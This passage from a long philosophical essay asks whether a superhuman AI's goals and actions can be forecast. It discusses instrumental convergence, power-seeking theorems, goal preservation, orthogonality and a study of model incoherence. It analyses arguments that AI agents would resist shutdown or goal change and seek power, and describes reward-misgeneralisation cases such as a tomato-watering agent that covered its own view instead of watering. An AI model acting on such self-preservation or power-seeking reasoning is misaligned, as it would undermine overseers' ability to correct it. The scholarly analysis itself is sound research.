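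The comparison with markets works much better for estimates than for plans. Markets set prices, but nobody knows how to use one to design a nuclear reactor and be confident that no engineer could improve the design. Markets are also efficient partly because thousands of traders look for errors to profit from, whereas a single machine has to find its own. We therefore need separate evidence of efficiency in each domain, especially for a mind that is excellent at some things and poor at others.

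### When the forecast of a result is reliable

As Read the Sequences points out, a passenger can predict that a friend will get them to the airport only if the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. More generally, predicting that an agent will reach some result requires that we know its goal, that it really is stronger in the relevant domain, and that the result is achievable.

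Any of these can fail. Someone may have modified the chess engine to lose. An engine that excels at ordinary chess may be hopeless at a version with different rules. Even the best driver in the city can't get you to the airport if the only bridge to it has collapsed.

If you are 90% sure of each condition, and the three are independent, the chance that they all hold is $0.9^3$, or about 73%. Greater capability makes the second condition more likely to hold, and often the third, but not the first. If you are only 50% sure that an agent wants a result, you can't be 99% sure that it will bring that result about, however capable it is, unless its other possible goals would probably also lead it to do so. How anyone could know the goals of a more general machine is a separate problem.

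We also have trouble knowing what a more capable agent could achieve. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if you showed them a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining it, they wouldn't recognize it as a good solution, because they didn't know the relevant physics. So if a more capable agent wants something we think is impossible, we should be slow to predict that it will fail, unless a proved limit or a law of physics rules it out.

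### Side effects

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we need to predict an agent's behaviour even if we know its goal. They are responding to the argument that nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because it is enough to know that the move will bring it closer to winning. They reply that a system is safe only if its outcomes fall within a set that we would accept, and that judging this requires predicting what the system will do.

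They also doubt that we can learn a system's goal without first predicting its behaviour. If the "goal" is just a summary of what the system tends to do, using it to predict behaviour is circular. If the system acquired its goal in training, we have to find out what it acquired. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Its designers think it has learned to solve mazes, but it may have learned to like red floors, and when it gets red paint, it covers the ground with it. They grant that knowing a goal that engineers had built in directly would solve the prediction problem, but they see no sign that advanced systems will have such goals.

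Even if we know the agent's goal, side effects remain a problem. A forecast that the agent will reach its goal is reassuring only if we would accept every outcome in which it does. Suppose our club player bets on still having a queen after 20 moves against Stockfish. The player can be almost certain of losing the game but have very little idea whether they will win the bet. Similarly, the passenger knows that the car will reach the airport, but not whether the driver will get a speeding fine.

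The air conditioner is a better example because its side effects are much harder to foresee. An eleventh-century householder who trusted a visitor from the future to cool the house would have been right about the result. But they could not have known that the machine would heat the air outside, or that some of the gases used in air conditioners would leak and damage the ozone layer, which even the engineers who first used those gases didn't know.

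So the objection is right about side effects. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may even concede too much when they say that knowing a built-in goal would solve the problem. With a complete account of an agent's preferences, we would know which side effects it would rather avoid, but the side effects that occur also depend on which methods work best, and a more capable agent may know far more about that than we do.

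Still, we can sometimes predict limits on side effects without knowing the method. Any drive to the airport takes time and energy, and a chess engine that can only make legal moves will never capture its own pieces. Forecasts like these are useful if they cover the side effects we care about.

### When the agent reacts to the forecast

So far we have assumed that the agent doesn't change its behaviour because someone has predicted it. Suppose instead that A and B each choose 0 or 1. A does the opposite of what it predicts B will do, and B copies what it predicts A will do. If both predictions are correct, their choices $a$ and $b$ satisfy

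$$a = 1 - b \qquad \text{and} \qquad b = a$$

It follows that $a = 1 - a$, which is false whether $a$ is 0 or 1. So at least one prediction must be wrong, however intelligent A and B are. If both toss coins instead, each can correctly assign a 50% probability to each of the other's choices, but this doesn't help either of them.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that a single defiant person can make a forecast fail. He calls someone *contrapredictive* if they care more about proving the forecaster wrong than about choosing the option that is otherwise best. Such a person doesn't need to hear the forecast. If they know what information the forecaster has and can reason from it equally well, they can work out the forecast themselves and do something else. That information therefore can't support a correct forecast of their exact choice.

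Scriven accepts that vague forecasts can succeed. You can be fairly confident that someone choosing among 20 options won't choose the seventh. But ruling out one of 20 equally likely options reduces your uncertainty only from 4.32 bits to 4.25.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise that both people can finish their calculations. The forecaster has to work out what the defiant person will think, including what that person will expect the forecaster to think. If, for example, each needs to do one more step than the other, they can't both finish. If only the forecaster finishes, the forecast is correct, but a forecaster who can't finish has to guess. Lewis and Richardson conclude that for every forecaster there could be someone who defeats that forecaster, but that Scriven has not shown that anyone could defeat every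 possible forecaster.

This doesn't help us much with a defiant superhuman mind, since it can probably calculate more than we can. But an agent often has no reason to defy a forecast of its success. If you tell a chess champion that they will win, they won't lose just to prove you wrong. Defiance is a problem when being predictable puts the agent at a disadvantage, as in war and card games.

Even then, we can sometimes predict the result. Scriven points out that someone who chooses at random among $n$ options reduces a forecaster's chance of guessing correctly to one in $n$. Suppose our club player plays rock, paper, scissors and rolls a fair die to decide each throw. On average they will win a third of the time, lose a third and draw a third against any mind that can't see or influence the die, so we can predict the average result without knowing the opponent's strategy or even its goal.

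Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use self-prediction to argue that highly intelligent systems can't be predicted at all. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation in advance. If a fairly simple method could predict whether the system would do something harmful, the system could use the method on itself and learn the result before deliberating. They conclude that no such method exists.

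The argument includes no proof of its first assumption, which rests on intuitive appeal. The assumption is plausible for close decisions, such as whether to have pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but much less plausible for coarse forecasts. Before thinking about dinner at all, most people can be practically certain that they won't decide to eat the plate. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that every bounded prediction is impossible.

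### Bargaining without contact

Some uses of prediction require much more than a forecast of who will win. LessWrong describes *acausal trade*, in which two agents with no contact each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Each may be unable to affect the other, and may lack direct evidence that the other exists.

The idea grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of 3.

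Now suppose the other player predicts your choice correctly with probability $p$ and makes the same choice it expects from you. If you cooperate, your expected score is $3p$. If you defect, it is $p + 5(1-p)$. Cooperating gives you more when

$$3p > 5 - 4p$$

which means when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Someone who considers only what their own choice causes will reject this calculation, because their choice can't affect what the other player has already predicted. They will defect.

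With these numbers, the other player doesn't need to predict you perfectly. But you need to know that it can predict you fairly well, and that it will match your choice instead of defecting and taking the 5 points. Our club player doesn't need to know anything like this about Stockfish.

Agents who reason alike can avoid some of the difficulty, because each can predict the others by examining its own reasoning. LessWrong describes a game in which Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, offers a billion dollars to 20 players. A player gets the money only if nobody else asks for it. If the players all reason alike, the best they can do is for each to ask with probability 1/20, and even then exactly one asks only about 38% of the time. Acausal trade is supposed to work between agents with nothing in common, who can't predict each other this way.

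Scott Alexander took the idea much further in *The Hour I First Believed*, which he posted on Slate Star Codex on April Fools' Day 2018 and presented as speculation. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a supercomputer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. You can offer a deal in your thoughts, the other player can read it in their simulation of you, and you can check your simulation of them to see whether they accept. Neither player has to trust the other, because each can see what the other will do.

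Alexander adds a second idea, a *values handshake*. Suppose one superintelligence wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. If they agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, they can avoid it by both rewriting themselves to pursue 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks. Alexander then supposes that every mathematically possible universe exists, and that superintelligences in different universes work out what the others are like. Each does better by joining a pact to adopt the average of all their values. The members of the pact in effect become a single mind that maximises the good of everyone who could join. This mind looks much like God, and Alexander identifies it with the moral law.

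Heinen (2022) argues in *Universes Out of Sync* that the trade fails whether or not the simulations are perfect. A perfect simulation of a universe would itself be a real universe, Heinen says, and Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate. A superintelligence has to look at its simulation to trade, so Heinen concludes that perfect simulations are useless to it. This isn't convincing, because a simulation running on a superintelligence's own computer is part of its own universe, and looking at it doesn't require contact with the original.

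Perfect simulations have a worse problem, similar to the one that Lewis and Richardson found in Scriven's argument. If A and B simulate each other in full detail, A's simulation must include B's computer, which is simulating A's computer, and so on. Each computer would have to hold everything in the other and more, which is impossible if both are finite. Each mind would need a shortcut, such as a proof about how the other decides.

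Heinen's objection to imperfect simulations is stronger. A small error at the start would grow until the simulation no longer matched the other universe, and nobody could detect the mismatch without observing that universe. A simpler mind would also fall behind when it simulated a more complex one. Heinen argues that the traders would therefore have to agree on a limit to their complexity, but they could reach that agreement only through the kind of trade the agreement was meant to make possible.

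A defender can reply that the traders don't need to simulate each other in such detail. LessWrong suggests that an agent could estimate how likely various kinds of partner are to exist and do small favours for each kind in proportion. In its toy example, one agent values time and another values space, and either might find itself in a universe rich in the resource that only the other wants. Suppose an agent could use its universe to gain 1 unit for itself or 10 for the other agent. If the other would return the favour in the reverse situation, and the two situations are equally likely, the trade is worthwhile as long as the chance that such a partner exists is above 10%. Each agent needs only a rough idea of the other's goals and some reason to expect the favour to be returned.

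The reply answers Heinen's point about small errors, because a rough idea of what another agent wants can be right even if a detailed simulation of its universe would soon go wrong. But according to LessWrong, real goals may be so varied and complicated that an agent can't conclude that any particular partner is likely enough to exist. The second requirement is harder still for a human, because we would have to predict whether a superhuman mind would keep its side of a bargain when it could gain by not doing so. It might predict fairly easily whether we would keep ours. If all we know about a distant mind is that it wants paperclips, we know what to offer it but not whether it would give us anything in return.

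## Whether a more capable mind's goals can be known in advance

To forecast what a superhuman mind would bring about, we need to know its goals, and nobody knows what goals such a mind would have because none exists yet. Much of the dispute about prediction is therefore about whether we could know those goals in advance. Bostrom thinks we could know something about them and describes three ways to make a forecast.

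### From the designers or from a human original

If designers can give a machine a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. We might be able to predict this before anyone builds the machine, if we know who will build it and what they want.

This route fails when the machine ends up with a different goal from the one its designers intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes small examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys, so when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

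The tomato agent's designers rewarded the wrong thing. The mistake with the keys is harder to catch, because an agent whose goal is to open chests and one whose goal is to collect keys may behave the same way throughout training.

Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow into disasters in advanced systems. The agents in the examples were very simple, whereas any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people mean by "cure cancer", but much weaker evidence about what a system would do, since one with bad goals could give the same answer.

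Bostrom's second route to predicting a mind's goals is inheritance. If engineers made a detailed digital copy of a human brain, the copy might have the original person's motives and keep some of them after becoming superhuman. Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt these motives. People's goals also change without any engineering. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake.

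Language models may inherit human goals and values without copying anyone's brain. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that their training texts express a great diversity of them. This makes a model more likely to have human-like goals than a mind with goals picked at random, but it isn't enough to predict which ones. A model could also describe every human value without holding any of them.

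### Goals that would help almost anyone

The remaining way to predict a mind's goals requires the least information about the mind. The thesis of *instrumental convergence* is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. Bostrom credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", tendencies they would show unless somebody counteracted them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, which an instrumental goal doesn't require.

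Bostrom lists five such goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal can give a machine reason to pursue some of them. Suppose a machine's final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check and recheck the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine loses nothing by checking and has no better use for its resources, it has no reason to stop.

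Bostrom gives exceptions to most of the goals on the list. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence of its own. A sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives after its rivals have taken all the available resources may find none left worth pursuing. Bostrom also accepts that we couldn't predict the specific actions a superintelligence would take towards these goals.

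We can forecast an agent's behavior to some extent without knowing what it wants. Suppose a machine has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to outcome A, and the right door leads to a room where the machine can choose between outcomes B and C. Since we know nothing about its preferences, we treat all six possible rankings of A, B and C as equally likely. A comes first in two of them, and B or C comes first in the other four, so we give the machine a two-in-three chance of going right.

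With $k$ outcomes behind the right door and one behind the left, the chance of going right is

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

which is 99% when $k$ is 99. If A is being switched off and the other outcomes are things the machine could do while running, we can predict that it will probably avoid being switched off.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed this kind of counting into a formal theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered agents that move among a finite set of states and receive a reward that depends on their current state. An optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible.

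The main trick is to swap rewards between states. In the two-door example, take any assignment of rewards that makes A the best outcome, and swap A's reward with B's. Now B is best and the machine should go right. Every assignment that favours the left door has its own partner that favours the right door, so assignments favouring the left can never be a majority. If the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1, two of the six possible assignments favour the left door and four favour the right. The argument works for any list of rewards, and the theorems extend it to much larger environments.

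Turner and colleagues define an agent's *power* in a state as, roughly, the reward it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently switched off is stuck with one state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states can take the better reward, which averages 2/3.

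Turner and colleagues apply the theory to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen forever. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations. They prove that, for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

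The theorems apply only to optimal agents in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems that learn their behaviour are rarely optimal. They also note that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, not an arbitrary one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### How much depends on the counting

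Thorstad shows that the theorems' results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. He replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can't leave once it enters, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. By this reasoning, engineers could solve the problem by telling their machines about Dreamland.

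We can do the same with the two doors. Suppose a machine that chooses to be switched off can also choose one of four colours for its standby light. The left door now has four outcomes behind it and the right has two, so the machine will choose to be switched off two times in three, even though the colour of a light shouldn't make that much difference.

A defender can reply that the differences between the four colours are practically irrelevant to most goals, while the differences between the things a running machine could do matter for many goals. That is plausible, but it assumes something about the machine's goals, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption.

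Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a shuffled version of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would make most shuffles favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to commit one.

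This seems right for agents whose values come from a reasonably good upbringing or training process. The theorems are more informative about agents whose training we know nothing about or whose training went wrong in some way we can't describe.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that Sia would benefit from having resources, and that Sia would be rational to pursue them. He gives the example that being a billionaire would help him achieve many goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

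Costs can reverse the forecast for the two doors. Suppose the machine values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1, and going right costs it $c$ on the same scale. Its chance of going right is then

$$\frac{2}{3} - c + \frac{c^3}{3}$$

This is 67% with no cost and falls to 47% with a cost of 0.2. Gallow argues that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so the claim some people make that a superintelligence could get resources at little cost is also an assumption about Sia's desires.

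The advantage also depends on the machine itself choosing between B and C after it goes through the right door. If a coin toss decides instead, the advantage disappears. Gallow proves that when Sia makes a single choice and each option has fixed odds of leading to each outcome, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options.

Gallow finds three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three options, Sia's probabilities of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Sia is also more likely to choose options that offer more choices later, and in many situations it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them.

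The bias towards keeping later choices open can be large. Suppose 26 prizes are offered, one a day, and each day Sia can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, the chance that Sia waits on the first day is 25 in 26.

But a bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If Sia makes a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, it is much more likely to make the odd decision to play than to take the safe option, because most of the possible plans begin by playing.

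Gallow concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence has some truth to it but is mostly false. The biases Gallow identifies make some choices more likely than others, but don't necessarily make any of them likely. Similarly, someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

The claim that resources promote almost any goal depends on an account of what it is to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that existing accounts don't support the dangerous form of this claim.

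### When we can compare two kinds of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad. He thinks there is some truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power, and tries to state it precisely. In his framework, an agent's options are lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some additional ones.

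An agent can't do worse by having extra lotteries to choose from, since it can ignore them, and it may do better. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that adds lotteries to the ones it already has. If the new position extends the old one in every direction, so that the agent can slightly improve on any lottery it had before, then practically every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. Gaining money or computing power might come close to extending an agent's position in this way.

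Survival also fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, and it could usually have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing.

But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could always predict which position a random agent would choose. His proof for three outcomes compares two positions. In the first, the agent can remove any one outcome and get an even chance of the other two. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An easy-to-please agent values the outcomes at 1, 1 and 0, while a hard-to-please agent values them at 1, 0 and 0. The table gives the best expected value each agent can get.

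| Position | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one outcome | 1 | 1/2 |
| Boost one outcome | 4/5 | 3/5 |

An agent that is happy with every outcome but one wants the power to avoid that outcome, while an agent that is happy with only one outcome wants the power to pursue it. We can't say which position a random agent would choose until we know which kind of agent is more common.

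The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. That position is about as good as possible for any agent, whatever its goals, so most agents would be tempted by it unless getting it meant giving up a great deal or they could already expect to do very well without it. If the agent instead lives among many rivals of similar strength, as people do, Tarsney thinks we may learn fairly little from instrumental convergence.

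The forecast gets stronger as the gap between the agent and everyone else grows. It is weakest for a mind slightly better than ours in a world with many other agents, and strongest for a mind so far ahead that nobody could stop it. This counts against the sceptic's view that prediction gets harder as the gap grows.

Tarsney leaves two gaps in the argument. An agent might dislike seeking power, so no forecast of this kind could be certain. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings.

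### How much power an agent would seek

An agent may want some power without wanting so much that it would harm anyone. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that a forecast of catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that a wide range of agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks neither the theorems nor the observation that training sometimes goes wrong provides a good argument for that claim.

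Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because states also hold back for fear of retaliation, which a much more capable machine might not have to worry about.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that forecasts of convergence usually assume the machine has one overriding goal. The paper argues that a mind in an unpredictable world needs many values to remain adaptable, so a superintelligence would keep them. This makes a machine obsessed with making paperclips less likely, but having many goals protects us only if at least one of them gives our welfare enough weight.

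### Whether a mind would keep its final goals

Even if we knew a mind's final goals today, we would need a reason to expect it to have the same goals tomorrow. Bostrom argues that a mind would usually keep its goals. If a machine that wants paperclips lets someone change that goal, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to resist the change.

Gallow supports this with a simple model. Sia will end up with prize *a* or prize *b*. If Sia changes its desires, it will choose *a*. If it keeps them, it can choose whichever prize it now prefers. Sia may also care whether its desires change, so it compares one outcome, "changed and got *a*", with the better of two, "kept and got *a*" and "kept and got *b*". As with the two doors, if Sia's desires for the three outcomes are equally random, it will keep its desires two times in three.

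It is easy to invent cases where an agent does best by changing its own goals. Gallow describes an agent, Sia, that wants only to push a left-hand button as often as possible. Pushing it gives Sia the goal of pushing the right-hand button, and pushing that one changes the goal back, so Sia can best achieve its original goal by repeatedly changing it. Bostrom's cases are more realistic. For example, an agent that nobody trusts might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others inspect its code to confirm this, so that it can make deals.

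Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. A defender of goal preservation can reply that the agent has to decide before the change takes place. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, still wants them when it decides, and it will refuse the change if it compares the two futures by the number of paperclips in them. The forecast that an agent will keep its goals then depends on whether it judges distant futures by its present goals. That is a fact about how the agent makes decisions, and it doesn't follow from the agent's intelligence.

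### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

A mind might also change its goals because it learned something. According to the *orthogonality thesis*, this need not happen, because almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A mind could have all these skills and use them to count grains of sand.

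The thesis draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* explains that followers of Hume distinguish sharply between beliefs and desires. If your beliefs don't fit the world, you should change them, but if your desires don't fit the world, you can try to change the world instead. A commenter on the article adds that a desire can still depend on a belief. If you want to drink what is in a glass because you think it is gin, you will stop wanting to when you learn it is petrol. Hume can accept this because you wanted that glass only as a means to drinking gin, which you still want to do.

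Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. An agent could have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or could become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would presumably schedule all his dental appointments for Tuesdays. His indifference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

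In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal could exist in our universe.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but people often read it as a claim about which minds are likely. Any four-digit number could be someone's PIN, but 1234 is a much better guess than 8068. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, but also thinks it fair to suggest that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. So the thesis rules out predicting good goals from high intelligence, but not predicting goals from how the mind was made.

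### Whether rational minds would come to agree

Followers of Immanuel Kant, as Oxford University Press describes them, think that only some things are worth wanting and that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge as they learn more. A commenter doubts that this is Kant's view, because Kant's basic moral principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If the commenter is right, a mind that accepted the principle might reject certain ways of treating people while still wanting almost anything. We could then rule out some of its actions without knowing its goals.

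*Moral realists* believe that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, a superhuman mind might discover those facts much as it discovers facts about physics. To predict its goals from this, we would also have to assume that the facts would motivate any mind that knew them, but plenty of people believe that lying is wrong and still lie. Bostrom grants that moral facts might motivate everyone who fully understands them, but argues that a mind could be superb at planning without having the abilities needed for that understanding.

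An Oxford University Press publication suggests one way the goals of superintelligences might converge. Knowledge helps with almost any goal, so superintelligences would try to understand the universe, an example of instrumental convergence. They might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and this discovery might lead every rational agent to abandon its old goals, including the final goal that had made knowledge useful. A machine that foresaw this might avoid the subject, but it can't always know in advance what it will find.

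Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, complains that stories portray superhuman machines as either benevolent or psychopathic, which are both human stereotypes. He suggests that insight might instead lead a superior mind to stop believing in a deep division between itself and the world, and he treats the fear of extinction as a sign of that belief. Such a mind might not value its survival for its own sake. But if it still wanted to achieve something next year, it would have Bostrom's instrumental reason to survive until then.

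Suppose Hume is right. If we know a machine's final goal, we can expect learning alone not to change it, so our forecast should remain good as the machine becomes more capable. If we don't know the goal, we can't infer anything about it from the machine's high intelligence.

Suppose all sufficiently capable minds converge on the moral truth. If that truth includes things we already believe, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, we can predict that none of these minds will do it. If these assumptions are true, we can make this prediction without knowing who built the minds or how.

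Superhuman minds might converge on truths we don't know. According to an Oxford University Press publication, they might discover a higher purpose in which humans don't matter. Trying to build a friendly superintelligence could make things worse. To look after us reliably, it would have to understand first-hand what it is like to have goals and experiences, and a mind with that understanding might be the kind that would adopt that higher purpose.

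Convergence of this kind would support much of the sceptic's claim that we can't predict these minds, because we wouldn't know what they wanted. If rival companies built two such minds, we could still predict that the minds would eventually agree about final goals, and that neither would keep counting sand unless sand turned out to be surprisingly important. But we couldn't work out from this what would happen to us.

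### Whether current models pursue any consistent goal

Forecasts based on goals work only if a mind pursues its goals consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail more like agents with the wrong goal or like agents with no consistent goal. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

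A model's error is all bias if it always chooses the same wrong answer, and partly variance if its answers vary. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which ranges from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when none is.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about risky behaviour by AI. Across all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

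Part of the reason is that harder questions take longer. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were clearly more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, variance came to account for most of the remaining error, so even a system trained to pursue one target can fail mostly by being unreliable.

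Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group ranked various animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, and we may know more about the inconsistencies of famous humans than about those of worms.

The headline result is easy to misread because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise even when variance doesn't. Suppose an old model has an error of 10 and a new model has an error of 4, with variance accounting for 2 in each. Error-incoherence has risen from 20% to 50%, although the new model's answers are no more scattered and its total error is much lower.

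Incoherent errors also don't imply incoherent preferences. Someone who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess differently each time if they don't know the answer. The closest test of preferences used open-ended questions about safety, which have no single correct answer. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. That is hard to reconcile with a firm wish to survive, though some of the responses may have differed only in wording.

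Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, instrumental convergence will predict less than Bostrom thought, because an agent that drifts from one aim to another won't accumulate much power for any of them. But they studied models from 2025. They also found that averaging several attempts or allowing a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence, so engineers could remove some of it.

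There is also a limit to how inconsistent a superhuman mind can be. Total error is the sum of squared bias and variance, so a system with very little error must have very little of either. If a machine reliably completes year-long projects better than any human team, its results can't vary much by the standard we use to judge them, though they could still vary a great deal in ways that standard doesn't measure.

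## What a superhuman mind's behaviour shows about its goals

Once a machine exists, we can watch what it does instead of guessing its goals from its designers, its training texts or what would be useful to almost any agent. Bostrom thinks that even if it behaves well in thousands of varied trials, we could be badly wrong to conclude that its goals are good. His reason resembles one that some philosophers of religion give for not judging God by the state of the world.

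### Suffering that seems to serve no purpose

In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe asked readers to imagine a fawn caught in a forest fire. The fire burns it horribly, and it lies in agony for several days before it dies. No human ever learns of it. Rowe's argument runs:

1. An all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented some intense suffering, such as the fawn's, without losing a greater good or allowing something at least as bad.
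2. A perfectly good being would prevent any suffering it could prevent on those terms.
3. Therefore no being is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good.

Most theists accept line 2. Rowe's evidence for line 1 is that nobody can think of a good that required the fawn's suffering, so there probably isn't one. Unlike the omnipotence paradox, his argument doesn't depend on finding a contradiction in the idea of God.

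*Sceptical theism* is the view that humans are too limited to judge whether God has good reasons for allowing an evil. The legal philosopher Danaher writes in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) that, on this view, the fact that suffering seems pointless doesn't justify concluding that it is.

Stephen Wykstra, an early defender of this reply, proposed a condition for such steps. Going from "I see no reason" to "there is no reason" is justified only if it is reasonable to think that, if there were a reason, things would probably look different to you. Someone who sees no dog in a bedroom can conclude that there isn't one, but they can't conclude anything about dust mites from not seeing any. Wykstra thought we can't conclude anything from not seeing God's reasons either, since we are about as likely to see them as a one-month-old baby is to see its parents'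 purposes.

Rowe later answered that loving parents stay with and comfort a child who has to go through a painful treatment. If God had reasons we couldn't grasp for allowing people to suffer, we should expect him to comfort them similarly, but many people who suffer terribly feel no such comfort. Rowe accepts Wykstra's condition here and tries to meet it by naming something that would look different.

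Michael Bergmann stated the sceptical view as four principles, which Danaher condenses into the claim that we have no good reason to think the possible goods and evils we know of, and the connections between them, are representative of all there are. Similarly, if you had read one shelf of a huge library without knowing how the librarian chose its books, and none were in Greek, you couldn't infer that the library has no Greek books. An atheist could accept this claim too, since it concerns only how much we know about value.

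### What critics think it costs

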